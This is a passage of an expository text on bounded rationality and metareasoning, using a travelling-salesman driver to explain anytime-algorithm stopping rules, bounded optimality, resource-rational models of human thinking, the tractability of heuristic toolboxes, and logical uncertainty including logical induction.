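Boddy and Dean (1989), in *Solving Time-Dependent Planning Problems*, applied performance profiles to a simulated robot courier that delivers parcels on a grid with a fifth of the squares blocked. The robot can spend time improving the order of its deliveries or planning a path between two stops. Travelling between stops takes about three times as long without a planned path. In this small world, exchanging pairs of connections until no exchange shortens the tour gives tours within 2 per cent of the shortest on average. They cite an average gap of about 8 per cent for similar methods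 on tours of 100 cities.

The robot can plan later paths while travelling along earlier ones, without adding to the total time. The scheduling method therefore works backwards from the last path, giving each path as much planning time as is useful. Before the robot sets out, the method also sets the time spent ordering the stops to minimize the expected total time.

The five-city driver can do the same. After one sweep he has the tour of length 20, which he can drive as A-E-C-B-D-A. The shortest tour can be driven as A-E-C-D-B-A, so both begin by going to E and then C. A second sweep was not worth delaying his departure for, but if computing while driving adds nothing to his total, he can leave after the first sweep, do the second on the way, and turn toward D when he reaches C. He then drives 19 units, and the sweep he did before leaving adds 2, for a total of 21.

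### Deciding how long to decide

Estimating the value of a sweep also takes time. The driver can't know exactly how much the sweep will save without doing it. A rough estimate is quicker, but he may need another estimate to decide whether it is worth making. John Conlisk, in *Why Bounded Rationality?* (1996), described how this leads to an infinite regress. An economist who accounts for the effort of solving a problem gets a new problem, which is usually harder and also takes effort to solve. Savage may have had something similar in mind when he suspected that allowing for the effort of thinking would lead to paradox.

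The regress would be harmless if each level took much less computation than the one below. If deciding whether to do a sweep took a tenth as much computation as the sweep, deciding whether to make that decision took a tenth of that, and so on, all the levels together would add only about 0.22 units to the sweep's 2 units. But nothing guarantees that the amounts shrink like this, because deciding how best to think about a problem can be harder than solving it.

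Barton Lipman gave a different reply in *How to Decide How to Decide How to...* (1991). He proved that, under certain conditions, the infinite series of decisions has a fixed point, a description of the agent's problem that already contains all the higher-level questions, so going up one more level changes nothing. This removes the suspicion that Type II rationality is incoherent. The proof is less useful to a driver, because showing that a fixed point exists doesn't provide a way to find it, and the description may be far more complicated than the map.

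A rational agent cannot be required to justify every computation by first calculating its value, because the regress would prevent it from ever starting. But the agent could still stop sensibly, since people follow many good rules that they did not choose by calculation. A driver who stops looking for a better route after two more minutes without improvement may be doing the right thing without having shown that it is right.

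### When choosing computations is hard too

When an agent cannot find the best tour in time, finding the best use of its time can be just as difficult. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm proved this in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (2003).

In their first case, an agent must divide its time between anytime algorithms working on separate problems. Suppose a dispatcher has ten minutes of computer time and three maps. The program needs six minutes to improve the tour on the first map, which saves 13 kilometres. On each of the other two maps, it needs five minutes and saves 10 kilometres. If it stops earlier, it saves nothing. The dispatcher should skip the first map and save 20 kilometres on the other two. The numbers are the same as in the example of the shopper choosing among a lamp and two books. With any number of maps, this choice is the knapsack problem,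 so deciding whether a given total saving is possible is NP-complete.

In the second case, an agent has several options and must decide which to examine next based on what it has found so far. This is NP-hard even when examining a single option is extremely simple. In the third case, the agent can ask a limited number of questions to find out what state the world is in. Choosing the questions well is PSPACE-hard in general, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. These problems include all of NP.

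These are worst-case results, and the problem in the first one can be easy to solve. If the dispatcher measures time in whole minutes and has a few hundred of them, a computer can find the best division with a small table. If every program also has steadily diminishing returns, she can give each minute to the map where it will save the most. Difficult instances require times that take many digits to write, and programs that achieve nothing for a while and then improve suddenly.

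Boddy and Dean avoided a similar difficulty by restricting how the robot may schedule its computation. There are exponentially many ways to divide a tour into pieces and alternate between reordering them and planning paths. They considered only simple schedules, such as finishing all the reordering before planning any paths, and could find the best of these quickly, though a schedule they excluded might be better. Zilberstein (1996), in *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems*, surveyed other solutions for systems that combine several anytime algorithms.

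### Looking one step ahead

The cheapest way to stop is to compare acting now with acting after exactly one more step, and to treat the comparison as free. Write U(q, t) for the utility of acting at time t on a solution of quality q, and Pr(q′ | q) for the probability that one more step of length Δt turns quality q into q′. Hansen and Zilberstein give the one-step estimate as

Σ Pr(q′ | q) · U(q′, t + Δt) − U(q, t)

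where the sum runs over all the qualities q′ that the solution may have after the step. The agent continues as long as this is positive. It does not need to consider what it would do after that step.

The paper proves that no other stopping rule does better if computing the estimate takes negligible time and the estimate, once zero or below, would stay there at every later time and higher solution quality. The second condition holds when expected improvements shrink as the solution gets better and the penalty for each extra minute is at least as large as for the one before. Picking tours at random meets this condition because the expected gain falls from 1 unit at length 24 to 0.58 at length 23 and 0.08 at length 20, while the penalty for trying another tour stays the same.

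Other computations do not meet it. Suppose the driver has the tour of length 20 and is wondering whether to check another one by adding up its distances, none of which he has looked at yet. Each addition is one step. Finding out that the new tour contains a short connection will not make him switch, because even the tours that contain CE, the connection whose tours are shortest on average, have an average length of 22. One addition is therefore worth nothing, however little time it takes. Under the one-step rule he does not begin, even though all five additions together might have shown him a tour of length 19.

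The driver can avoid this trap by treating the whole check as one step, but he has to know that the five additions belong together. For a program that improves in bursts, perhaps nobody knows in advance how long a useful step is. Hansen and Zilberstein mention a method of computing probabilities, studied by Horvitz and John Breese, whose expected improvement is flat at first and substantial only later.

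### Stopping rules learned from other maps

An agent can look further ahead if it works out its stopping rule beforehand. Hansen and Zilberstein start at the latest possible time, when the agent has to stop, and work backwards. If V(q, t) is the best expected utility the agent can achieve from quality q at time t, then

V(q, t) = the larger of U(q, t) and Σ Pr(q′ | q) · V(q′, t + Δt)

The first value is for stopping and the second for continuing. Because V on the right includes the best later decisions, the rule allows a few steps that bring no improvement if a large gain is likely to follow. With m levels of quality and n time steps, the calculation takes about m²·n operations. For a hundred levels and a thousand steps, that is ten million, which a computer can do almost instantly. Although metareasoning is hard in general, stopping a single program optimally is easy if the probabilities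 are given and the current quality is all that matters for predicting the next.

If checking the solution's current quality takes time, the same method can also determine how often to check. It may be best to run the program for a minute, check the quality, and then either stop or run it for a fixed time without checking again.

Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein compared these rules in *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction* (2018), using 50 instances of each of five sizes, from 50 to 90 cities. A program improved each tour by the Lin–Kernighan method, which exchanges varying numbers of connections, and applied the stopping rule about ten times a second. The utility of a tour rose with its quality and fell exponentially with time. Some rules used statistics from earlier runs, while the others fitted a curve to the program's progress on the current map and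 extended it to predict later progress. The table shows the range of average losses in utility over the five sizes.

| How far the rule looks ahead | Predictions from earlier runs | Predictions from the current run |
|---|---|---|
| **One step** | 34 to 57% | 14 to 37% |
| **Many steps** | 1.8 to 3.7% | 1.1 to 1.6% |

With a step of a tenth of a second, a short pause in the program's progress is enough to make a one-step rule stop too early. The researchers chose the penalty for computing time so that neither stopping at once nor running to the end was a good policy, and the losses could be quite different with other penalties. Still, the gap between the rows is wide enough that looking only one step ahead is clearly risky for this kind of program.

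Statistics from earlier runs also take a lot of computation to collect. Svegliato and his co-authors note that collecting them often means solving more than a thousand instances to completion, which may be impossible for hard problems, and starting again whenever someone changes the program. The statistics are averages, so they may not fit the map at hand. Fitting a curve to the current run avoids this work but relies on the program improving in a regular pattern. If a program has been stuck for ten minutes and is about to find a much better tour, its progress so far looks the same as that of a program that has finished improving.

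With tours, nobody can also see how good the current one is. Hansen and Zilberstein point out that the shortest tour may have length 100 on one map and 250 on another, so length alone is a poor guide to how much improvement is left. The ratio of the current tour's length to the shortest length would be a better guide, but computing it requires knowing the shortest length.

A lower bound can help decide when to stop, sometimes without any probabilities. Once researchers knew that a better tour of Sweden than Helsgaun's could save at most 69 units, anyone who only wanted to drive the tour could have stopped computing if continuing would have taken more effort than 69 units of travel. In the five-city example, the first relaxation gives a lower bound of 18. If the driver has a tour of length 20, he can save at most 2 units. Another sweep takes the equivalent of 2 units, so it cannot leave him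 better off. If his tour has length 23, the bound allows a saving of up to 5 units, so he still needs an estimate of how much another sweep would save.

### Fixed policies

The driver can also follow a policy that he never reconsiders, such as "do one sweep, then leave". He then spends no time on metareasoning, so the regress cannot start. In the example, he uses 22 units on average with this policy, compared with 21.5 if he looks at the tour before each sweep.

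Whoever chooses the policy must also decide how long to spend choosing it, so the regress returns. But a dispatcher can choose one policy for many trips. If she spends the equivalent of 1,000 units finding the better of these two rules and her drivers use it 10,000 times, her work adds 0.1 units to each trip and saves 0.5. This is worthwhile even if she hasn't found the best possible rule or proved that 1,000 units was the right amount to spend.

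A fixed policy fails when conditions change. If a customer is waiting and a sweep now adds 5 units to the total, doing one sweep and then leaving gives an average total of 25, which is worse than driving the first tour without computing. A driver who compares those 5 units with the expected gain would notice this, provided the comparison did not take too long.

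## The best program for a limited machine

The dispatcher who compared two stopping rules for 10,000 trips was choosing between programs, not between tours. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, extended this kind of comparison to all the programs that a given machine can run. They call a program bounded-optimal if none of the others has a higher expected utility in the environments the machine will meet:

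l* = argmax over l in L(M) of Σ p(e) · U(l, M, e)

Here L(M) is the set of programs that machine M can run, p(e) is the probability of environment e, and U(l, M, e) is the utility of everything that happens if M runs program l in e. "Argmax" is the program that makes the sum largest. For a salesman's computer, an environment is a map with a deadline. The designer supplies the utilities, and the program need not contain them.

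The ideal decider also maximises expected utility, but it chooses from all possible responses to its information, including those no program can produce in time. Russell and Subramanian mention a chess program that always finds the right move but may take 10^50 times too long. It would lose every game on time, so a cruder program that moves in time has a higher expected utility.

Their definition also differs from Good's Type II rationality, which requires the best computation for each decision. An agent that had to find that computation first would face a regress of deciding how to decide. A bounded-optimal program avoids this regress because it can contain a good stopping rule without having to justify it.

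### Tours in one second

Suppose a machine performs a billion steps a second and the van leaves one second after the program starts. A program's score on a map is the length of the shortest tour divided by the length of the program's tour, or zero if the program finds no tour in time. The programmer has two procedures, Held and Karp's exact method and a local improvement method such as two-edge exchange. We assume local improvement takes a few milliseconds and scores 0.95 on average, whatever the number of cities.

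Held and Karp's method needs about 920 million steps for 21 cities and 2 billion for 22. The best program that uses these two procedures therefore counts the cities first. It runs the exact method if there are at most 21 and local improvement if there are more. With a different deadline, it should switch at a different size, provided the machine has enough memory:

| Time before departure | Most cities the exact method can handle |
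|---|---|
| **0.1 seconds** | 18 |
| **1 second** | 21 |
| **1 minute** | 26 |
| **1 hour** | 31 |

The best program also depends on which maps the machine is given. If the machine has room for only one of the two procedures, the exact method's average score equals the share of maps with at most 21 cities, so it is the better choice only if that share exceeds 95 per cent. If the cities always lie on a circle, a third program can sort them by their position around the circle and find the shortest tour for thousands of cities within the second. On ordinary maps, that program would produce long, zigzagging tours.

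For a map of 22 cities, the program that switches methods at 21 cities returns a tour that is probably a few per cent too long. The exact method would not have finished in time, so the longer tour is not a defect in the program. A program that stored the shortest tour of this map would do better on it, but no machine has enough memory to store the shortest tour of every map it might be given.

But we have compared only a few of the programs in L(M). A modern solver can often find the shortest tour of many more than 21 cities in a second, and nobody knows which program is best. Russell and Subramanian's proofs are similarly limited to machines that run ready-made procedures one after another, each with a known running time and average quality.

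For such machines, they prove that with a known deadline it is enough to run the best procedure that finishes in time. If there is no deadline but each second subtracts a fixed amount from the result's quality, it is enough to run the procedure with the highest quality after the deduction. In the example, the exact method's quality is 0.05 higher than local improvement's before any deduction. The exact method is worth using for up to 20 cities if each second subtracts 0.1, and for up to 23 if each second subtracts 0.01.

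When the deadline is uncertain, it helps to run several procedures, from quick and rough to slow and accurate. Suppose there are 21 cities and the van is equally likely to leave at any moment in the next two seconds. The exact method finishes in time with probability 0.54, so its expected score is 0.54. A program that runs local improvement first has a tour ready almost immediately and scores about 0.98.

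Russell and Subramanian simulated a similar problem, in which a machine reads postcodes on letters. It can use any of 40 neural networks. The slower networks are more accurate, but the machine has to stop when the next letter arrives. At about six letters a minute, on the same hardware, the best sequence of networks achieved 7 per cent more utility than the best single network. The advantage grew as the arrival times became less regular.

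### Ignoring constant factors

Strict bounded optimality is sensitive to details. If someone makes a program 1 per cent faster without changing its method, the old version may no longer be bounded-optimal. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a weaker property. A program l is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are constants k and n₀ such that

V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n) for every program l′ and every n > n₀

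where V* is a program's lowest utility in any environment of size n, and kM is the machine M made k times faster. In other words, l may need a faster machine to match its rivals, but the same increase in speed has to be enough for all large sizes.

If only correct answers count and their utility falls with running time, this property is the same as optimality in the usual sense, which means that no other algorithm beats the worst-case running time by more than a constant factor. Held and Karp's method is not quite optimal in this sense, because a known method is faster by a slowly growing factor.

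With a fixed deadline, every program has the weaker property, asymptotic bounded optimality, because all programs score zero on large enough maps. No program can even print a tour of a trillion cities in one second, for example. The property is informative only when some programs still do better than others on larger problems.

In practice, it is mainly useful when a program does not know its deadline. In the simple setting above, the program can run the best procedure for a deadline of one time unit, then the best for two units, then for four, and so on. The earlier runs together take less time than the current one. On a machine four times as fast, this program therefore always has an answer at least as good as that of a program designed for the actual deadline.

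### People as limited machines

In 2015 Thomas Griffiths, Falk Lieder and Noah Goodman applied bounded optimality to human thinking. The brain takes the place of the machine, and simple mental procedures, or heuristics, take the place of programs. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best heuristic for a situation as the one that maximises

E[u(result)] − E[cost]

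The cost is the value of the time and mental capacity that the person could have spent on other decisions. To apply the formula, a researcher describes the problem that a mental ability solves and assumes a set of basic mental operations and a cost for each. The researcher then derives the best procedure using these operations, compares its predictions with people's behaviour, and revises the assumptions if the fit is poor.

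Russell and Subramanian wanted to design good programs. Lieder and Griffiths instead want to explain how people think, and they say explicitly that they are not proposing a new standard for judging people.

They cite, among other evidence, an experiment that Andrew Caplin, Mark Dean and Daniel Martin published in 2011. It suits the salesman's case because the participants had all the information they needed and only had to compute with it. Each option was a sum written out in words, such as "seven plus four minus two plus one", and was worth its total in dollars. Participants saw 10, 20 or 40 sums at once, each with three or seven additions and subtractions. They could change their selection at any time, and the researchers paid them for whichever sum was selected at a randomly chosen moment, so it made sense always to have the best sum found so far selected.

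Participants missed the highest sum much more often among forty long sums than among ten short ones. Most behaved like Simon's satisficers, with an aspiration level that changed with the number and length of the sums. Lieder and Griffiths note that satisficing with an adjustable level is the best strategy for some problems of this kind, so participants who didn't check every sum did not necessarily choose badly.

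Other experiments fit less well. When people judge whether more dots on a screen are moving left or right, researchers can calculate the viewing time that would earn the most points per second. According to Lieder and Griffiths, people watch for longer than that.

A researcher could explain this by assuming that people dislike errors more than the points imply. That may be true, but the theory is weaker if researchers can decide how much people value accuracy and speed after seeing the results. Economists can likewise fit almost any purchases if they may choose the utility function afterwards. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) points to a related difficulty, which is that two equally hard problems can justify different amounts of thought, depending on how much a further step would help. Someone who gives up quickly may therefore have judged correctly that more work was pointless.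 A convincing test has to measure or change how much people value accuracy and speed independently, for instance by paying them more for speed and checking whether they stop earlier by the predicted amount.

### Paying for computation

In *I Don't Want to Think about it Now* (2011), Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass model an agent that chooses among Turing machines, which are idealised programs. The agent's utility depends on both what the program does and how complex it is, so extra computation can lower the agent's utility. Complexity may mean running time, memory use or some other measure.

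Suppose a driver gets €10 for answering a budget question correctly, loses €100 for a wrong answer and gets €1 for declining to answer. Checking one tour takes effort worth 10 cents to him, so checking them all costs at most €1.20 for five cities, €6 for six and €36 for seven. If checking tours one by one is the only method he knows, his best program does so for up to six cities and declines when there are more. Similarly, Savage's person can refuse to compute a remote digit of π without violating this theory.

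*Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) contrasts this approach with models that limit computation but don't count its use against the agent. In the example with the one-second deadline, the machine loses nothing by computing until the van leaves, so it may as well use the full second. Halpern and Pass's driver may stop long before he reaches any limit. Their approach can explain why people often keep what they have, since the effort of comparing it with the alternatives may outweigh the gain they expect.

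Game theory also changes when computation reduces a player's payoff. Rock-paper-scissors normally has only one stable pair of strategies, in which both players choose at random and neither can gain by switching. *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) considers what happens if choosing at random carries a slightly larger penalty than a fixed move. Against a random opponent, every move does equally well, so a player can avoid the extra penalty by always playing rock. The opponent should then always play paper, which gives the first player a reason to switch to scissors, and so on. No pair of strategies is stable, although standard game theory guarantees a stable pair in any game with finitely many players and moves.

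### Is the best program easier to find than the best tour?

*On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) distinguishes between how a limited agent should best depart from the ideal and what a procedure can compute. The main objection to bounded optimality is that the best way to depart from the ideal may itself be too hard to compute.

Suppose a machine will only ever be given one map and has just enough time to print a stored tour. The best program for it prints the shortest tour, so finding that program means finding the shortest tour. A fast method for finding bounded-optimal programs would therefore solve the TSP quickly too, so finding them is NP-hard.

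A wider range of maps doesn't generally make the best program easier to find. A memory of eight megabytes can hold any one of 2^(2^26) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Russell and Subramanian admit that strict bounded optimality is probably hard to achieve when there are many programs to choose from.

Perhaps we could avoid this by restricting agents to very simple rules. Gerd Gigerenzer and other psychologists argue that people have an "adaptive toolbox" of such rules, which evolution and learning have fitted to their surroundings. For example, a driver could follow this rule with almost no thought: if a customer is waiting, go to the nearest city each time; otherwise, use local improvement for more than 21 cities and the exact method for 21 or fewer.

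Choosing the right rules is harder. Otworowska, Blokpoel and colleagues (2018), in *Demons of Ecological Rationality*, argue that the toolbox theory has only moved the intractable computation into the process that is supposed to produce good rules. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2019), in *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox*, analyse that process with a simple model. An environment is a list of situations, each defined by which events are present and which actions are satisfactory. A toolbox consists of ordered rules of the form "if this event is present (or absent), take that action", and its quality is the share of situations in which it selects a satisfactory action.

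With 100 events and 10 actions, there are about 3 × 10^198 possible toolboxes, but as with tours, the number alone doesn't prove that the problem is hard. The proof uses a reduction from the problem of deciding whether k fire stations can be placed in a network so that every junction has a station or is next to one. Each junction becomes a situation in which the right response to a red light is to act, with one light for the junction itself and one for each neighbouring junction. One more situation has no lights, and the right response there is to wait. A toolbox with k rules can handle all the situations only if k stations can cover the network.

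Finding a toolbox of limited size that reaches a given quality is therefore NP-hard. Rich and colleagues prove that this remains true even if we know that a good toolbox exists, and also if the environment changes by only one event, situation or action at a time. A small change in the environment may require a completely different toolbox, so improving the old one step by step can get stuck, just as improving a tour step by step can.

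They also prove that the problem is hard for any required quality above zero. This is less damaging than it sounds, because if there are only two actions, and in every situation at least one of them is satisfactory, then always taking the action that is satisfactory more often succeeds at least half the time. The problem can be hard when the required quality is low only if there are many actions or many situations in which no action is satisfactory.

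Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2012), in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, criticise psychologists who claim that people solve an NP-hard problem and then explain how they do it with a fast heuristic. In the five-city example, a person who started from A and solved the TSP would find a tour of length 19, while a person who used the nearest-city rule would find one of length 23. A psychologist who accepts the rule therefore has to give up the claim that people find shortest tours. Saying, as Friedman does, that people only behave as if they computed the best answer doesn't avoid the problem. Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2018), in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations*, examine five readings of "as if" and conclude that on every one the behaviour must still be feasible to compute.

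### A standard that nobody has to compute

Defenders of bounded optimality can reply that a standard applies whether or not anyone can work out what meets it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that the same axioms of arithmetic determine correct answers for children and adults, but are not advice on how to teach either group. Likewise, the definition of a bounded-optimal program determines how well a machine could perform, but doesn't provide a method for achieving that performance.

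This reply is sound, but defenders of the ideal decider can use it too. Russell and Subramanian point out that their standard, unlike the ideal decider's, is always feasible, because by definition some program that the machine can run meets it. This advantage is real but limited, because the programmer doesn't know which program that is. In the same way, the driver can drive the shortest of his twelve tours but doesn't know which one it is.

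The programmer has more time, however. Richard Bellman, Michael Held and Richard Karp may have needed months to develop their method, but a dispatcher can use it in a second, and millions of users can benefit. Lieder and Griffiths similarly argue that people never have to solve the formula for the best heuristic themselves, because evolution, childhood development and learning have already found good heuristics for most decisions, though probably not perfect ones.

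Russell and Subramanian prove that a learning method can produce a program close to the best one if it meets certain conditions. Suppose that, for every running time, the method finds a procedure whose quality is within 0.02 of the best possible, and that it estimates each procedure's quality to within 0.01. The program built from these procedures then scores at most 0.02 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.04 below the bounded-optimal one. The estimation error counts twice because the method may underrate the best combination and overrate the one it chooses. The theorem assumes that such a learning method exists, but for many kinds of procedure, finding a nearly optimal one is a hard problem.

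Rich and colleagues reply that evolution and learning are subject to the same hardness result as any other method. A lucky accident might explain how people acquired one good toolbox, but the environment keeps changing, so they would have had to be lucky repeatedly. If P and NP differ, no feasible process can guarantee a good toolbox in every environment that allows one. But evolution only had to work in the environments our ancestors lived in, and those may have been easy, as many real maps are for TSP solvers. Rich and colleagues accept this possibility, but conclude that the theory of the toolbox is incomplete until someone identifies the features of the environment that make adaptation feasible, which seems a fair demand.

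Bounded optimality therefore moves the hard problem from choosing a tour to choosing a program. This is worthwhile when the program will be used on many maps and its designer has much more time than its users. Bounded optimality also gives the right result for the 22-city tour, which is longer than necessary even though nothing is wrong with the program that produced it.

It is usually harder to tell how close a program is to the best possible one than to tell how close a tour is to the shortest. A solver can compute a lower bound on the length of the shortest tour, but there is no comparable general method for programs, although proofs are possible in restricted settings such as the machines with ready-made procedures. A dispatcher can still test two programs on a thousand of last year's maps with the same deadline. If one gives clearly shorter tours on average and next year's maps will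 be similar, she should use it, even though she doesn't know how much better a third program might be.

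## Probabilities for facts that only computation can settle

Suppose a dispatcher wants to know whether any tour of a new map is shorter than 2,315 kilometres. The distances determine the answer, so the axioms of probability require her to give the sentence "no tour of this map is shorter than 2,315 kilometres" a probability of either 1 or 0. But she has not solved the map, and last year's maps may give her good reason to be 80 per cent sure that the sentence is true. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a fact that follows from what one knows but that one has not computed.

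### Where 80 per cent can come from

Suppose the map has 1,000 points placed at random in a square with sides of 100 kilometres. In 1959 Jillian Beardwood, John Halton and John Hammersley proved that when n is large, the shortest tour of n random points in a square of area A is about β × √(nA) long, where β is a constant. The length grows with the square root of n because four times as many points mean four times as many connections, each about half as long, so the tour only roughly doubles in length.

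Nobody knows β exactly. Experiments put it at about 0.7124, which gives 2,253 kilometres for this map. The proven limits are much wider. A city's two connections are together at least as long as the distances to its two nearest neighbours combined, which gives a simple lower limit of 5/8, or 0.625, for random points. *New Bounds for the Euclidean TSP Constant* (Dong and Cao, 2026) proves that β lies between 0.6421 and 0.8810, which would allow lengths from 2,031 to 2,786 kilometres.

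Dong and Cao also give narrower limits, 0.6536 and 0.8749, which hold with probability at least 0.9998. Since β is a fixed number, this probability describes their method, which uses random samples. If they repeated it with new samples, the limits would be wrong in at most 2 of every 10,000 runs on average. The dispatcher's 80 per cent also has to describe a method.

The formula is exact only in the limit as the number of points grows. Points near the edge of the square have neighbours on one side only, which makes the tour longer. *The random link approximation for the Euclidean traveling salesman problem* reports that such effects depend on the ratio of a map's boundary to its area, so in the plane they shrink like 1/√n. For 1,000 points that is about 0.03, so the formula should be off by a few per cent, or several dozen kilometres. We can estimate the correction from maps that other people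 have solved. Suppose their shortest tours average 2,310 kilometres, with a standard deviation of 30, and follow a normal distribution. The probability that no tour of the new map is shorter than 2,315 kilometres is then 43 per cent.

The dispatcher now runs two quick programs on her map. One finds a tour of 2,340 kilometres, and the other solves the relaxation and proves that no tour is shorter than 2,300. If she cuts off the normal distribution at these two lengths, the probability rises to 58 per cent. But this ignores how close the relaxation usually comes to the shortest tour. Suppose she has also solved 100 random maps of this size, and in 80 of them the shortest tour was at least 15 kilometres longer than the relaxation's minimum. She then has reason to be 80 per cent sure that no tour of the new map is shorter than 2,315 kilometres.

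| What the dispatcher uses | Probability that no tour is shorter than 2,315 km |
|---|---|
| **Typical lengths for 1,000 random points** | 43% |
| **These lengths, a tour of 2,340 km and a lower bound of 2,300 km** | 58% |
| **Her record of how far shortest tours exceed the lower bound** | 80% |
| **The shortest tour, with a proof** | 0% or 100% |

She knows the same distances in every row, but what she should do depends on the probability. Suppose a tour shorter than 2,315 kilometres would bring the driver home a day earlier and save a €100 hotel bill, while smaller reductions in distance don't matter. An exact solver costs €25 to run. If she is 80 per cent sure that no such tour exists, running the solver would save €20 on average, so she should use the tour she has. At 58 per cent, it would save €42 on average, so she should run it.

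The record is useful only if the new map resembles the old ones. If the customers live along a few roads, or if someone designed the map to be hard for solvers, as Hougardy and Zhong did, the shortest tour may be much further above the lower bound than her record suggests.

### Relaxing the axioms

By the usual axioms, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. In *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967), Ian Hacking proposed that a person should have to follow this rule only once she knows that A implies B. The dispatcher may then be 80 per cent sure of a claim until the solver settles it, when she has to change to 0 or 100 per cent. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues object in *Logical Induction* (2016) that such proposals leave open what the probability should be before then. Hacking's rule alone would also allow her to be 3 per cent sure, for example.

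I. J. Good had noticed the problem by 1950. In 1977 he introduced the term "dynamic probability" for an estimate that can change through thinking alone, as when a chess player examines more moves and becomes less confident of winning, although the position has not changed. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of open problems in AI safety, points out that we cannot expect such estimates to obey the laws of probability, because obeying them also takes computation. It adds that under later theories, including Halpern and Pass's, the agent is still supposed to use probabilities for the results of unfinished computations.

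Haim Gaifman's *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004) applies the probability axioms only locally, to a limited set of sentences and the inferences the agent can make between them. Suppose the dispatcher considers the sentence "no tour is shorter than L" for L = 2,300, 2,305, 2,310 and 2,315, and has already proved the first. She sees at once that the sentence for a higher L implies the one for a lower L, so the sentence for the higher L can't be more probable. Probabilities of 100, 97, 90 and 80 per cent are acceptable, but 100, 97, 75 and 80 are not. She can meet this condition without knowing which of the unproved sentences are true.

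Other philosophers keep the idea that a probability measures a set of possible worlds, but add impossible worlds in which logical truths fail. Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, asks what such a world would be like. If he overlooks that a chess move allows checkmate in two, he does not imagine a situation in which his opponent's bishop cannot move. Similarly, a salesman may think that the five cities have no tour shorter than 20, but he does not believe any of the things that could make him right: that A-B-D-C-E-A is not a tour, that one of its distances differs from the table, or that 2 + 4 + 6 + 3 + 4 is not 19.

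David Lewis suggested in 1982 that people store information in separate fragments and do not always combine them. Schwarz finds this more promising but still too simple, because people can often combine two or three facts but fail with seven or eight. In his view, the chess player and the salesman have all the information but cannot access it in the form they need.

That describes the dispatcher well. Her table of 499,500 distances contains the answer in a form she cannot use to choose a route. But it does not provide the probability she needs to decide whether to pay for the solver.

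A theory of logical uncertainty has to specify which implications an agent must respect at a given time, because otherwise even well-founded probabilities seem to lead to absurd bets. GreaterWrong's *Logical Uncertainty* gives an example with a remote digit of π, which we can adapt to the dispatcher. One of the statements "some tour is shorter than 2,315 kilometres" and "no tour is shorter than 2,315 kilometres" contradicts the distances. A contradiction implies everything, including that the dispatcher will receive a billion euros. She gives each statement a probability of at least 20 per cent, so she should apparently expect at least €200 million. The mistake is to use an implication that she has not derived. She does not know which statement is contradictory, and once she finds out, she will give it a probability of zero.

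### Who could win money from the dispatcher?

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the axioms of probability by arguing that anyone who violates them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. If this argument applies to logical facts, a rational person must know all of them. Suppose the dispatcher will pay 80 cents for a ticket worth €1 if no tour is shorter than 2,315 kilometres. A bookmaker who has already found a shorter tour can sell her that ticket at no risk. But losing to someone with a faster computer is no more irrational than losing a bet on a horse race to someone with inside information.

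It would be different if she also sold tickets for "no tour is shorter than 2,310 kilometres" at 75 cents. Someone who knew nothing about the map could buy one, sell her a ticket for 2,315 kilometres at 80 cents, and keep the extra 5 cents. Whenever he had to pay her €1, his own ticket would also be worth €1. Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley turned this distinction into a general criterion. An agent may lose to people who know more, but no efficient method should be able to win unlimited amounts from it at limited risk.

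"Logical Induction" describes an agent's beliefs as prices in a market. Each sentence has a share that is worth €1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 80 cents represents a probability of 80 per cent. The agent publishes new prices every day and has to buy or sell as many shares as anyone wants at those prices. A separate program keeps adding to a list of proven sentences. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.

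A trader is a program that produces a buying and selling strategy for each day. The strategy may use all prices up to and including that day's, but the program's running time on day n must be polynomial in n. We value a trader's shares before anyone has proved or refuted the sentences by considering every combination of true and false that simple logic, applied to the sentences proven so far, has not excluded. A trader exploits the market if the values of its holdings, across all these combinations and all days, never fall below some fixed amount but can grow without limit. The agent is a logical inductor if no trader exploits the market.

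For instance, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader that buys one share a day risks 50 cents each day until the proof appears on the list. After that, every share it owns is certainly worth €1, and it gains 50 cents a day without further risk, so it exploits the market.

Traders' orders must also change continuously with prices, without sudden jumps. Otherwise there might be no suitable price for a sentence such as "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". Traders should buy this sentence if its price is below 50 cents, because it is then true, and sell it at 50 cents or more, because it is then false. A trader that switches gradually from buying to selling does neither at some price in between.

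### Setting the prices

To show that a computer can produce such prices, Garrabrant and colleagues first list all polynomial-time traders. They pair every program with every polynomial time limit, and a program that exceeds its limit on some day does not trade that day. Each trader also gets a budget, and the computer scales down its orders if they could cost more than that.

The computer then combines all these traders into one. It includes every trader once with a budget of €1, once with €2, and so on, because there is no way to tell in advance how much a successful trader needs to risk. Trader number k with a budget of b euros has a weight of 2^(−k−b) and starts trading on day k. If any single trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, only more slowly.

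So it is enough to find prices at which the combined trader cannot gain. Suppose it contains only two strategies, both trading shares in the same sentence. At a price of p, the first orders 3 × (0.9 − p) shares and the second orders 0.5 − p, where a negative order means selling. Together they order 3.2 − 4p shares, which is zero when p is 0.8. At that price, the first strategy buys 0.3 shares and the second sells 0.3, so the combined trader makes no net trade and cannot gain.

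With many sentences, the combined trader's order for one may depend on the prices of the others. Suppose we adjust all the prices at once, raising each by the number of shares the trader would buy or lowering it by the number it would sell, while keeping every price between zero and €1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only sentences priced at €1 and sells only sentences priced at zero, and neither trade can make money.

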